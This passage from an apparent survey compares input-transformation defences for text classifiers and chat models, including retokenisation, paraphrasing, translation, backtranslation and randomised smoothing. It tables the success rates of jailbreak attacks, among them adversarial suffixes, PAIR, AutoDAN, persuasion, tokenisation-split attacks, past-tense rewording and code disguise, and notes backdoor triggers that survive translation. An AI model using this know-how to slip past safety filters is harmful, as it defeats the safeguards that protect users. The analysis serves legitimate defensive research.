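Misspellings are harder, because the right correction depends on the word the writer meant. In "the actng was boad", "actng" almost certainly comes from "acting", so a spelling corrector can fix it without changing the meaning. But "boad" is one edit away from "bad", "bold" and "board". A corrector that picks "bold" turns a bad review into a good one, and an attacker can search for typos that cause this mistake.

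*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) assigns a shared code to words that a typo could confuse, which avoids having to guess the intended word. The classifier learns from sentences written in these codes. If "bad", "bold" and "board" share a code, "boad" gets that code too. The typo then doesn't affect the classifier's decision, but the classifier can't distinguish a bad performance from a bold one, even in a correctly spelt review.

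In the strictest version, two words share a code whenever the same typo could come from both, and so do all words connected by a chain of such pairs. "At" and "about" end up together because each has a typo in common with "abet", even though they have none in common with each other. A second version looks for the grouping that maximises

γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

Stability falls as a word's typos spread over more codes, with common words weighted more heavily. Fidelity falls when words share a code. Under the paper's definition, giving the same code to two words with frequencies p and q lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q). If one word is a hundred times rarer than the other, the loss is about a fiftieth of that from joining two equally common words, so the method mostly loses distinctions involving rare words. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

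They tested this on BERT, an early language model that developers often adapt for classification, using six tasks such as judging film reviews. The attacker could make one edit per word, by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, but had to leave the first and last letters in place. This allows 78 versions each of "the" and "was", 182 of "movie" and 390 of "miserable", so "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The corrector is a neural network by Pruthi and colleagues (2019).

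| System | Clean | Under a limited search for typos | Against every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| With spelling corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| Shared codes, strict version | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Shared codes, balanced version | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The last column gives a figure that is available for almost none of the image defences. Most sentences have fewer than nine possible encodings, however many misspellings there are, so Jones and colleagues could test them all. No stronger attack of the same kind can lower the figure. The discreteness of text helps the defender here. Rounding images of digits to black and white allows a similar exact count, but they note that this approach worked poorly on colour photographs.

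The guarantee covers only these typos, not synonyms or suffixes, and the method lowers clean accuracy by ten points. The classifier also has to be trained on the codes, so the defender can't add the method to a model that is already trained. It would also suit a chat model badly, because confusing words such as "bold" and "bad" can change the meaning of a user's question.

Typos do matter for chat models, however. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, replaced eight random characters in harmful requests to OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model. The model's share of unsafe answers rose from 0 to 19.5%, although nobody had chosen the typos to fool it. A spelling corrector in front of the model might restore some of these refusals, but a defence that scrambles characters to break up an attack risks causing more unsafe answers.

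### Cutting the same text into different tokens

Retokenisation splits a prompt into different tokens without changing its text. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text. The tokeniser then splits new text by applying these merges in the same order. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example.

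Suppose a tokenizer has learned to join "a" and "t" into "at", and then "c" and "at" into "cat". Normally, "cat" becomes one token. BPE-dropout, a method from machine translation, skips merges at random. If it skips the second merge, the model receives "c" and "at". If it skips the first, the second can't happen either, and the model receives three separate letters. At a drop rate of 0.4, "cat" stays whole 36% of the time, becomes two tokens 24% of the time and three tokens 40% of the time.

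Jain and colleagues expected retokenisation to disrupt adversarial suffixes, because the search that finds a suffix tunes a particular sequence of tokens. They tried drop rates from 0.2 to 0.8, found that 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco, and averaged the results over four random runs. The suffixes came from a search on Vicuna and Guanaco without retokenisation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

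| Model | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, drop rate 0.4 | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, drop rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6 | 11 | 79 | 52 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 33 | 95 | 52 |
| Falcon | 78 | 73 | 70 | 78 |

Retokenisation undid about two thirds of the suffix's effect on Guanaco and a little over a third on Vicuna. A light blur or JPEG compression worked much better against attackers who only wanted to redirect a click. Jain and colleagues describe Falcon's rate as unchanged, but their table shows a rise of eight points. Retokenisation had no successful attack to undo on Falcon, which answered more harmful requests without the suffix than with it.

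It also made the models slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

The second column of the table shows a side effect with no obvious parallel in images. Vicuna answered almost twice as many plain harmful requests once their tokens were broken. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests tokenized in the usual way, but carries over poorly to other tokenizations. The effect was small for Guanaco and reversed for Falcon, which rarely refused even before the tokens were broken.

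### Newer models read broken tokens better

Vicuna and Guanaco date from 2023, and later models handle unusual token splits better than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues randomly split the questions in 20 benchmarks into tokens and measured how much of its normal performance each model kept. In a second test, they split all the text into single characters.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
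|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These splits are probably finer than those at a drop rate of 0.4. Wolf and colleagues drew splits in a similar way and got prompts 3.6 times as long as normal. Zheng and colleagues found that performance generally falls as the pieces get smaller, so a milder setting should reduce performance less. On some tasks, a different split improves performance. Llama-3.1 described computer code correctly 82.9% of the time when it received single characters, compared with 68.6% with normal tokens. Grouping digits in threes from the right raised its accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

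Retokenisation has this property, unlike any image filter in this field, because it destroys no information. The pieces still spell out the same text, whereas blur removes detail. Wolf and colleagues prove that an ideal model would predict its answers equally well from any split of the prompt. All of the lost performance on clean prompts therefore comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the split, which training can reduce.

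Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, did this with a small Llama model on letter puzzles. Random splits cut the accuracy of the normally trained model by 29.8%, while training on random splits preserved accuracy. Another option, which needs no retraining, is to put ten solved examples in the prompt and split those randomly too. With a larger Llama model, random splits of the question lowered accuracy on the puzzles from 83.8% to 72.3%, and splitting the examples as well raised it to as much as 80.7%. The gains on general multiple-choice questions were modest. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the loss of accuracy also depends on the language of the prompt.

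The effect of a split varies widely with where it falls. Wolf and colleagues tried 526 single splits in twenty sentences and measured how well OLMo-2 predicted a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, but 39% of splits made it more likely, and the worst made it 56 times less likely. One badly placed split in a short prompt can change the answer, whereas random noise on thousands of pixels largely averages out.

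*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) is the broadest test of retokenisation as a defence, covering 59 small chat models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Retokenisation reduced the average attack success rate to nearly 20% for most of the eleven kinds of attack, and worked especially well against automatically found suffixes. It helped some model families less, and attacks on StableLM models still succeeded 20% to 60% of the time.

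Part of this success comes from confusing the model. One model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer, which counts as a failed attack. In the study, retokenisation also degraded the models' normal performance. Confusion probably explains much of the improvement against fluent jailbreaks, since breaking up tokens doesn't change the words that make those jailbreaks work. A stronger model that could still understand the broken-up text would lose this accidental protection.

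### Refusals that depend on the split

Attackers can exploit the side effect on refusals. Geh and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can search for a way to split a harmful request into tokens so that the model answers it, without changing a letter. The attacker has to feed tokens directly to the model, so the attack doesn't work on chat services that accept only text. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, it succeeded on 40% of harmful requests to OLMo-2-7B.

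They also trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The probe recognised every harmful request with normal tokens, 60% with random splits as fine as the attacker's, and 32% with the attacker's own splits. A second probe, for the topic of the request, did no worse under the attack than with equally fine random splits. The model still represents what the request is about but is less likely to represent it as something to refuse.

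The 60% figure is worrying for a defender because the retokenisation defence consists of random splits. The splits in this test were probably finer than a careful defender would choose, but the result points in the same direction as the one on Vicuna.

Jain and colleagues had proposed training models to refuse retokenised requests, and Wolf and colleagues did something close to it. They fine-tuned the model to respond to a randomly split prompt as the original model responds to the normal one. In one version, the training loss adds up the differences between the two models' predictions for each token of the reply:

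L = Σⱼ KL( p(yⱼ | normal prompt) ‖ q(yⱼ | split prompt) )

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to the next token, given the same earlier part of the reply, and KL is a standard measure of how far q departs from p. This training reduced the success of the splitting attack from 40% to 2%, while refusals of safe requests stayed at about 7%. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced the attack's success only to 31.5%, so the training also has to include harmful requests in broken form. The trained model also gave unsafe answers to at most 1% of the requests with eight changed characters, although this training included no typos. Training lowered accuracy somewhat on general benchmarks and made the Llama-3.2 model refuse more safe requests.

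Such a model could weaken the retokenisation defence. Gao and colleagues argued that a random image transformation stops protecting a classifier once the classifier has learned to ignore it. Likewise, if a language model responds identically to every split of a prompt, including prompts with an adversarial suffix, then splitting the suffix no longer disrupts the attack. The training also did not reliably make the models themselves resistant to suffixes. For two of the three models tested, the version trained on predictions was easier to attack than the original with suffixes from BEAST, a fast search method. A version that matched internal activations at the end of the prompt was more resistant than the original for all three.

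### Noise on the vectors

The closest text equivalent of blurring an image or adding pixel noise is transforming the token embeddings. Their values are continuous, so a defender can add noise to them or filter them, as with pixels. In Llama-2-7B, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) presents RESTA, a defence for chat models. RESTA makes ten noisy copies of the user's embedded prompt and leaves the system prompt unchanged. The model predicts the next token of the reply from each copy, and the system appends the most common prediction to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model continues the reply using the prompt without noise. Stopping the noise early saves computation, and relies on the observation that a reply that starts as a refusal usually remains one.

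They compared several kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes all 4,096 numbers independently. Another kind moves the embedding e only along its own direction:

e′ = e + z · e/‖e‖

Here z is a single random number with standard deviation σ. Directional noise changes the vector's length but keeps its direction, unless z is negative enough to flip it. The direction may carry much of the meaning. For the same σ, ordinary noise is also much larger, with a typical length of 64σ (because √4,096 is 64) compared with about σ for directional noise.

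The tests used Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B with ready-made attack prompts that were not designed to overcome the noise. RESTA lost less usefulness for the protection it gave than SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in the prompt and votes over whole replies. To test whether the noise or the voting scheme explained the difference, Hase and colleagues kept RESTA's token-by-token vote but replaced its noise with random character changes, which made the trade-off relatively poor. This is good evidence that noise on embeddings damages meaning less than noise on characters, at least for these two older models. However, adding noise to embeddings requires access to the model's internals.

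### Denoising and filtering inside classifiers

Two further methods, both for classifiers, act even later, on the vectors from the model's last layer before it assigns a label. Strictly speaking, they transform the model's representation of the input rather than the input itself.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts diffusion purification. It trains a small extra network to predict noise added to these vectors for clean texts. In use, the system makes ten noisy copies of the vectors, denoises each in five steps and classifies the average. The starting noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, according to the published settings, whereas DiffPure used about 0.3 on pictures with values from −1 to 1. The vectors and pixel values have different scales, but DiffuseDef clearly adds too little noise to mask the perturbation, as DiffPure was meant to do.

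Principal component removal, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, call PuRe, is a linear filter. It stacks the token vectors of one text into a matrix X, finds the direction v along which they extend furthest, and subtracts that part from every token:

X′ = X − (Xv)vᵀ

If a text had two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the strongest direction v would be (1, 0), and removing it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), which is only the difference between the tokens. The linear image defence of Bhagoji and colleagues did the opposite and kept the strongest directions. Wang and colleagues argue that a few dominant directions make a text model easy to push across the boundary between two labels. They fine-tune the classifier with the filter in place, so the filter can't simply be added to a model that is already trained.

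The table shows percentage accuracy against TextFooler, an attack that finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with synonyms. The attack queries the defended system, so it at least partly tests the defence itself. DiffuseDef's baseline is a classifier that already had adversarial training, while PuRe's is an ordinary classifier.

| Defence | Model | Task | Clean, before → after | Attacked, before → after |
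|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuseDef | BERT | News topics | 95.0 → 94.8 | 54.7 → 84.5 |
| DiffuseDef | BERT | Long film reviews | 94.3 → 94.4 | 44.2 → 82.1 |
| DiffuseDef | BERT | Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.3 → 90.3 | 45.6 → 66.7 |
| PuRe | BERT | Short film reviews | 92.1 → 90.9 | 6.3 → 30.4 |
| PuRe | BERT | Opinion or fact | 97.4 → 96.8 | 25.3 → 67.9 |
| PuRe | Qwen2.5 | Short film reviews | 93.5 → 91.4 | 5.7 → 9.1 |

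DiffuseDef greatly improves accuracy under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text. On news topics, removing the averaging reduced accuracy under attack from 84.5% to 64.2%, and removing the denoising reduced it to 57.1%. But query-based attacks depend on small changes in the classifier's output, and random noise can hide those changes without making the classifier more robust. Attackers with access to the gradients did better. On film reviews, two such attacks reduced accuracy to 50.3% and 28.2%, compared with 15.5% and 3.4% for the adversarially trained classifier alone. In the image tests, attacks on random defences improved greatly once attackers averaged their gradients over many random draws, and the same method may also strengthen attacks on DiffuseDef.

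DiffuseDef also only slightly reduced the average distance between the internal vectors of attacked texts and those of the originals, from 12.5 to 10.7. As with image purifiers, the classifier often recovers the correct label even though most of the perturbation remains. The defence needs about six times as much computation as plain BERT, but less than running the whole classifier ten times.

PuRe's results depend heavily on the model. It helped BERT on every task but did little for Qwen2.5, a more recent model of the kind that chatbots use. Against two other attacks, it didn't help Qwen2.5. Removing the three strongest directions instead of one raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, and removing five lowered its clean accuracy to 87.6% with almost no further gain under attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks on larger generative models spread over several directions,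 so removing any single one does little good.

Denoising with diffusion models has also been used mainly to defend classifiers. The June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists three such defences for text classifiers and one for models that also take images as input, but none for the text prompts of a chat model.

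## Rewriting the prompt with another language model

A second language model can rewrite a chat prompt before it reaches the target model, which answers the user. Jain and colleagues proposed this as the text counterpart of the image autoencoder, with the prompt's meaning in place of the compressed code. The paraphrase should preserve the meaning of an ordinary request but lose the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix, because the suffix has no meaning to preserve.

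Suppose the harmless prompt "Write a short poem about autumn" is followed by twenty unrelated tokens. The defender's software adds an instruction such as "paraphrase the following sentences:" to the front and sends everything to the paraphraser. The paraphraser returns something like "Compose a brief poem on the theme of autumn", and the software passes only that sentence to the target model, so the unrelated tokens never reach it.

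Unlike a narrow autoencoder, which lacks the capacity to encode an arbitrary perturbation, a language model can copy twenty strange tokens exactly. It usually drops them because they don't look like part of the request, but an attacker who knows about the paraphraser can try to make it keep them.

### Paraphrasing against adversarial suffixes

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser, with a temperature of 0.7 to add some randomness to its wording and a limit of 100 tokens per paraphrase. The attacker had computed the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco without the paraphraser. The test also included Alpaca, another small open model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

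| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, whereas retokenisation removed between a third and two thirds of it. On Vicuna, paraphrasing also never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

Paraphrasing helped Alpaca little because the model answered 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing removes the suffix but keeps the request, so a reworded request to break into a computer network is still harmful. The target model still has to refuse it, which Alpaca rarely did. For the same reason, Guanaco's rate could not be expected to fall much below 31%.

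The small drop on Alpaca, from 95% to 88%, has a different cause. The paraphraser sometimes detected a harmful request and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase, so Alpaca never received the request. An attacker therefore has to get past the refusal training of two models. A paraphraser without refusal training wouldn't provide this protection.

On ordinary prompts, paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco, as measured by AlpacaEval. Part of the loss may have occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered the prompt instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

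Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Their detector measures how low a probability a language model assigns to a text. It caught nearly every adversarial suffix and flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts on average, depending on the version. If paraphrasing lowers quality as much for flagged prompts as for others, the average loss would fall to around 1%. But the detector wouldn't flag an attack written in fluent English, so it would reach the target model unchanged.

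### Translating the prompt and back

Translating a prompt into another language and back also changes its wording. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, used Google Translate to put prompts through three languages in turn and then back into English. They tested this mainly against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. PAIR's prompts are readable English, so they contain no meaningless string for translation to remove.

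Yung and colleagues argue that translation helps by replacing roundabout phrases with common ones. In their example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving", which a target model may recognise more easily as harmful. The translated prompts were 6–7% shorter than the originals and contained almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English ones.

On Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 52% with one intermediate language, and to 26% with three languages from outside the Indo-European family. Across four models, the defence stopped about 70% of the attacks. It did 10–30% better than four ways of rewording the prompt with GPT-4, such as paraphrasing it or replacing words with synonyms.

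GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school mathematics problems (87%) in their original wording, but only 357 (71%) after translation. Yung and colleagues call this a promisingly low impact, but few users would accept a chatbot that lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers. Word problems are a severe test because one mistranslated word can change the calculation, but many everyday prompts also depend on such details.

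Round-trip translation also defends text classifiers against attackers who haven't prepared for it. *Lost In Translation* (2023) reports that translation reduced the performance of six attacks by an average of 66%. The paper also presents a way to build attacks that still work after translation.

### Inferring the request from the answer

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses "backtranslation" in a different sense, to mean guessing a prompt from the answer it produced. The target model first responds to the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, a second model sees only the answer and guesses what request it responds to, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The target model then receives the guessed request, and the user gets the original answer if it complies or a refusal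 if it doesn't.

Unlike the usual f(g(x)), this method runs the target model f on the attacker's text first. The advantage is that the second model works from text the attacker didn't write. In one example, the PAIR attack had wrapped a request for a theft plan in a role-play about a criminal mastermind and told the model how to begin its reply. A paraphraser preserved the role-play, the request and the instruction about the reply, and GPT-3.5 complied. The second model guessed that the request was "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused.

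Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 against several kinds of attack. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for attackers who didn't know about the defence. AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt by trial and selection, and PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Target model | No defence | Paraphrase | Request inferred from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
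| Adversarial suffix | Vicuna-13B | 92 | 16 | 2 |
| Adversarial suffix | Llama-2-13B | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 92 | 20 | 6 |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 64 | 22 | 12 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 96 | 70 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-13B | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 92 | 62 | 30 |

Paraphrasing was weakest against AutoDAN on Vicuna and against persuasion on GPT-3.5. But it stopped AutoDAN completely on Llama-2, whose developers had trained it more carefully to refuse. The AutoDAN prompts probably only just got past Llama-2's refusal training, so any change of wording made it refuse again. Against PAIR on Vicuna, paraphrasing did about as well as three rounds of translation did in Yung's test, so the advantage of translation may depend on which model does the paraphrasing. The tests used only 50 harmful requests, and except for PAP, an attack counted as successful only if a judging model rated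 the answer's harm 10 out of 10.

Inferring the request leaves a harmless answer untouched unless the system wrongly refuses. A wrong refusal can happen when the second model guesses the request badly, so the system ignores a guess if the original answer would be an improbable reply to it. On Vicuna, answers to ordinary prompts had an average quality rating of 6.80 out of 10 without a defence. Inferring the request lowered the rating to 6.34 with this check and 6.11 without it, while paraphrasing lowered it to 6.69. With GPT-3.5 as the target, paraphrasing lowered the rating more (8.71 to 8.43) than inferring the request did (8.71 to 8.60).

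The method roughly doubled the time per ordinary prompt, from 42 to 87 seconds on one graphics card. Stopping the target model's second answer after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds, compared with 45 for paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues note that their method may fail if the attacker has the target model answer in a cipher, which the second model may not be able to read.

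Summarising the prompt would have a similar aim. A one-sentence summary could drop a role-play and keep the request inside it, as the guessed request did in the theft example. But a summariser works from the attacker's text, and it could also omit details that a user needs, such as five particular points to include in a 200-word letter.

### Masking words and refilling them

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill gaps in sentences. Li, Song and Qiu used one to purify the inputs of text classifiers by hiding some of the words at random and having the model fill the gaps from the surrounding words. MaskPure is a later method of the same kind. Masking serves the same purpose as random noise in diffusion purification.

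Hiding more words removes more of the attack but leaves less text from which to guess the originals. If the defender hides 30% of the words and the attacker changed only one, that word has a 30% chance of being hidden. If the attacker changed three words, the chance that all three are hidden is about 0.3³, or 2.7%. One pass will therefore rarely remove the whole attack, though removing one of the three words may be enough to restore the right label.

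Removing words and having a language model fill them in works better for a long film review than for a chat prompt. If the model replaces "tedious" with "slow", the rest of the review still shows that the critic disliked the film. In the prompt "delete the old backup", the other words don't indicate whether the missing word was "old" or "new".

### Asking a model to repair the text

A defender can also tell a model that the input may contain an attack and ask it to undo the damage. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin and Zhao, 2024) does this for classification. The prompt describes the task, states that some sentences may contain an attack, and includes instructions to keep the meaning and leave clean sentences alone. It also includes practical advice, such as changing as few characters as possible, correcting clear spelling errors and deleting redundant symbols. The repaired sentence then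 goes to the classifier, which is also a language model.

The evaluation covered six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, including judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attack, PromptAttack, uses a language model to alter characters, words or whole sentences to change the classifier's label while keeping the meaning. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, repair reduced the average attack success rate from 42% to 13%, and from 49% to 19% for a stronger version of the attack that learns from examples.

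Small changes were easiest to repair. With Llama-2 on film reviews, accuracy under the stronger attack was 30% without a defence. With repair, it was 85% for altered characters, 79% for altered words and 69% for altered sentences. (The paper's text gives the lowest result as 86.96%, but its table has 68.96%, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

The repairer failed to remove some obvious tricks. One attack added ":(" to the end of a favourable review, and the repairer left it there, so the classifier labelled the review negative. On the stronger version of this attack, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66% with the standard instruction to 92% after Lin and Zhao added a hint about such symbols. The improvement shows that a defender can easily update the instruction, but has to know what the attack looks like.

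Repair also fails when the attacker inserts "not". The new sentence is fluent and means the opposite, so the repairer cannot detect the change. This may not count as an adversarial perturbation, because a person who read only the altered sentence would also give it the new label.

### Rewriting training data with safe examples

The rewriters described so far rely on what the model learned in training. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) also give the rewriter examples of harmless text. They rewrite fine-tuning data rather than prompts, to stop attackers who plant harmful samples in that data. In a backdoor attack, the planted samples teach the model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears.

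For each training sample, the system searches a collection of harmless texts for the ones closest in meaning. It puts these and a safety instruction in front of the sample, then has a language model rewrite the sample. The developers then fine-tune on the rewritten data. They used a rewriter with its refusals removed, which should avoid the apologies that GPT-3.5 sometimes returned.

Halloran and Bhatt tested five backdoor attacks on four small Llama and Qwen models. In a second experiment, they made 2% of the 5,000 training samples harmful, without a trigger, and measured how often the fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests in general. The table gives averages over the four models, in per cent.

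| Treatment of the training data | Backdoor attack success | Compliance after poisoning without triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| Paraphrase, as in Jain and colleagues | 41.0 | 61.9 |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction | 40.2 | 59.8 |
| The same, with safe examples | 30.7 | 31.1 |

Before the poisoning, the models complied with 13% of the harmful requests on average. Paraphrasing nearly halved the success of the backdoors, which depend on particular phrases. It did very little against harmful samples without a trigger, and nothing on the two Llama models, presumably because a model learns the same thing from a paraphrased harmful sample as from the original. The safe examples helped much more because they changed what the samples meant.

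Rewriting took about a minute and lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean training set with safe examples, the resulting models scored at least as well on average across seven standard tests. They also offer a proof that safe examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but it doesn't establish how much more likely.

Changing the meaning is acceptable in training data, where developers need a useful collection of samples and can do without any particular one, but a user needs an answer to the question they asked. If a rewriter pulled every prompt towards the nearest harmless example, it would sometimes replace an unusual but legitimate question with a more ordinary one.

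### Attacks that survive and prompts that don't

A good paraphrase keeps the prompt's meaning, so it also keeps any attack that works through that meaning, most clearly role-play and persuasion. Some backdoor triggers survive too. According to *AdvBDGen* (2024), the ordinary sentence "Now answer the question." still worked as a trigger after translation into French, Russian or Spanish and back, as did triggers the attacker had encoded in the meaning of the text.

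Rewording can also help an attacker. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 attacks on 49 language models. The third most successful attack, with an average success rate of 13%, only puts the harmful request into the past tense. A paraphraser could make such a change by accident. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one hand-written jailbreak was more successful on Vicuna with paraphrasing than with no defence.

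Paraphrasing can damage prompts whose exact wording matters. If a programmer asks why a line of code fails, the paraphraser may correct the bug or describe the code in words, and the target model can no longer find the error. A request to proofread a sentence becomes useless if the paraphraser fixes the spelling first. Quotations, passwords and file names must also stay unchanged. Jain and colleagues suspect that the quality loss would be larger for prompts that include worked examples for the model to follow. Their limit of 100 tokens would also cut off or condense any long document.

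The defender could tell the paraphraser to leave code and quotations alone. But then an attacker could put the suffix inside quotation marks.

### The attacks that work on newer models

Paraphrasing did best against adversarial suffixes, which now make up a minority of known jailbreaks. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists 34 attacks, of which 23 work on the whole prompt, eight on individual tokens and three on both.

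Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful goals that each attack achieved in at least one attempt, with no added defence. The attackers had computed the suffixes on other models, mostly Vicuna and Llama 2. The plain request appears twice, with a different number of attempts each time.

| Attack | Attempts | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
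|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 83 | 7 | 5 |
| Adversarial suffix | 15 | 100 | 15 | 2 |
| Fixed template with a suffix | 15 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| Plain request | 36 | 94 | 8 | 6 |
| Request disguised as code completion | 36 | 99 | 97 | 24 |
| Request hidden in a series of other tasks | 36 | 100 | 98 | 60 |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the ordinary suffixes made the plain request little or no more successful, so paraphrasing would have little to remove. The template with a suffix was a partial exception on Claude. Requests disguised in code were far more successful, but a paraphraser would have to alter the code to remove the disguise, which would also damage programmers' ordinary prompts.

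Luo and Han did not include paraphrasing among their 15 defences. Among the defences that change the prompt, they report attack results only for those that add text, such as a reminder to behave responsibly or examples of refusals. These reduced attack success by 2% to 31% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The best single filter that blocks suspicious prompts instead of altering them reduced it by 80%.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer among the strongest models. In trial runs on the leading commercial models of 2026, Luo and Han found that the attacks almost never succeeded, even without an added defence. A paraphraser in front of such a model could therefore do little more to prevent these attacks, but ordinary users would still face the drawbacks of having their prompts rewritten.

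## Voting over many randomly altered copies

A system can alter an input many times at random, run the model on every copy and take a majority vote over the answers. This method is called randomised smoothing, and for images it comes with a proof that no perturbation smaller than a certain size can change the result. Gao and colleagues argue against random transformations but make an exception for this one. Several defences for prompts copy the procedure, but their proofs cover much less.

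### Why noise gives a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to a picture x, classify the noisy copy with an ordinary classifier f, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g answers with the most common class:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer under every perturbation shorter than

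R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length here means the total length of the change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The formula is the DiffCAP condition rearranged. Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on the clean picture x and an identical one centred on the attacked picture x + δ. If δ is short compared with the noise, the clouds largely coincide, and no classifier can give very different answers on them. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. With two classes, the attack then lowers the winning probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a perturbation of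 length 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, a tie.

The theorem depends only on the two probabilities for f, so it holds for a network of any size, and a cleverer attack cannot shrink R. It also implies that if an attacker has altered a picture by less than the altered picture's R, the system would have given the original the same answer.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies, then classify 100,000 more to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. The system abstains if that value is not above one half. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying one without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs.

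Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly and certifies up to a given length. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each length.

| Certified length | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

These lengths are small. A perturbation of length 1 can change a thousand pixel values by 8 each on the 0–255 scale. But changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 4, the usual budget in tests of diffusion purifiers on ImageNet, produces a perturbation of length about 6. The certificates therefore do not cover most of the attacks that researchers used against DiffPure, although the smoothed classifier may withstand some perturbations longer than R.

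### Denoising each copy first

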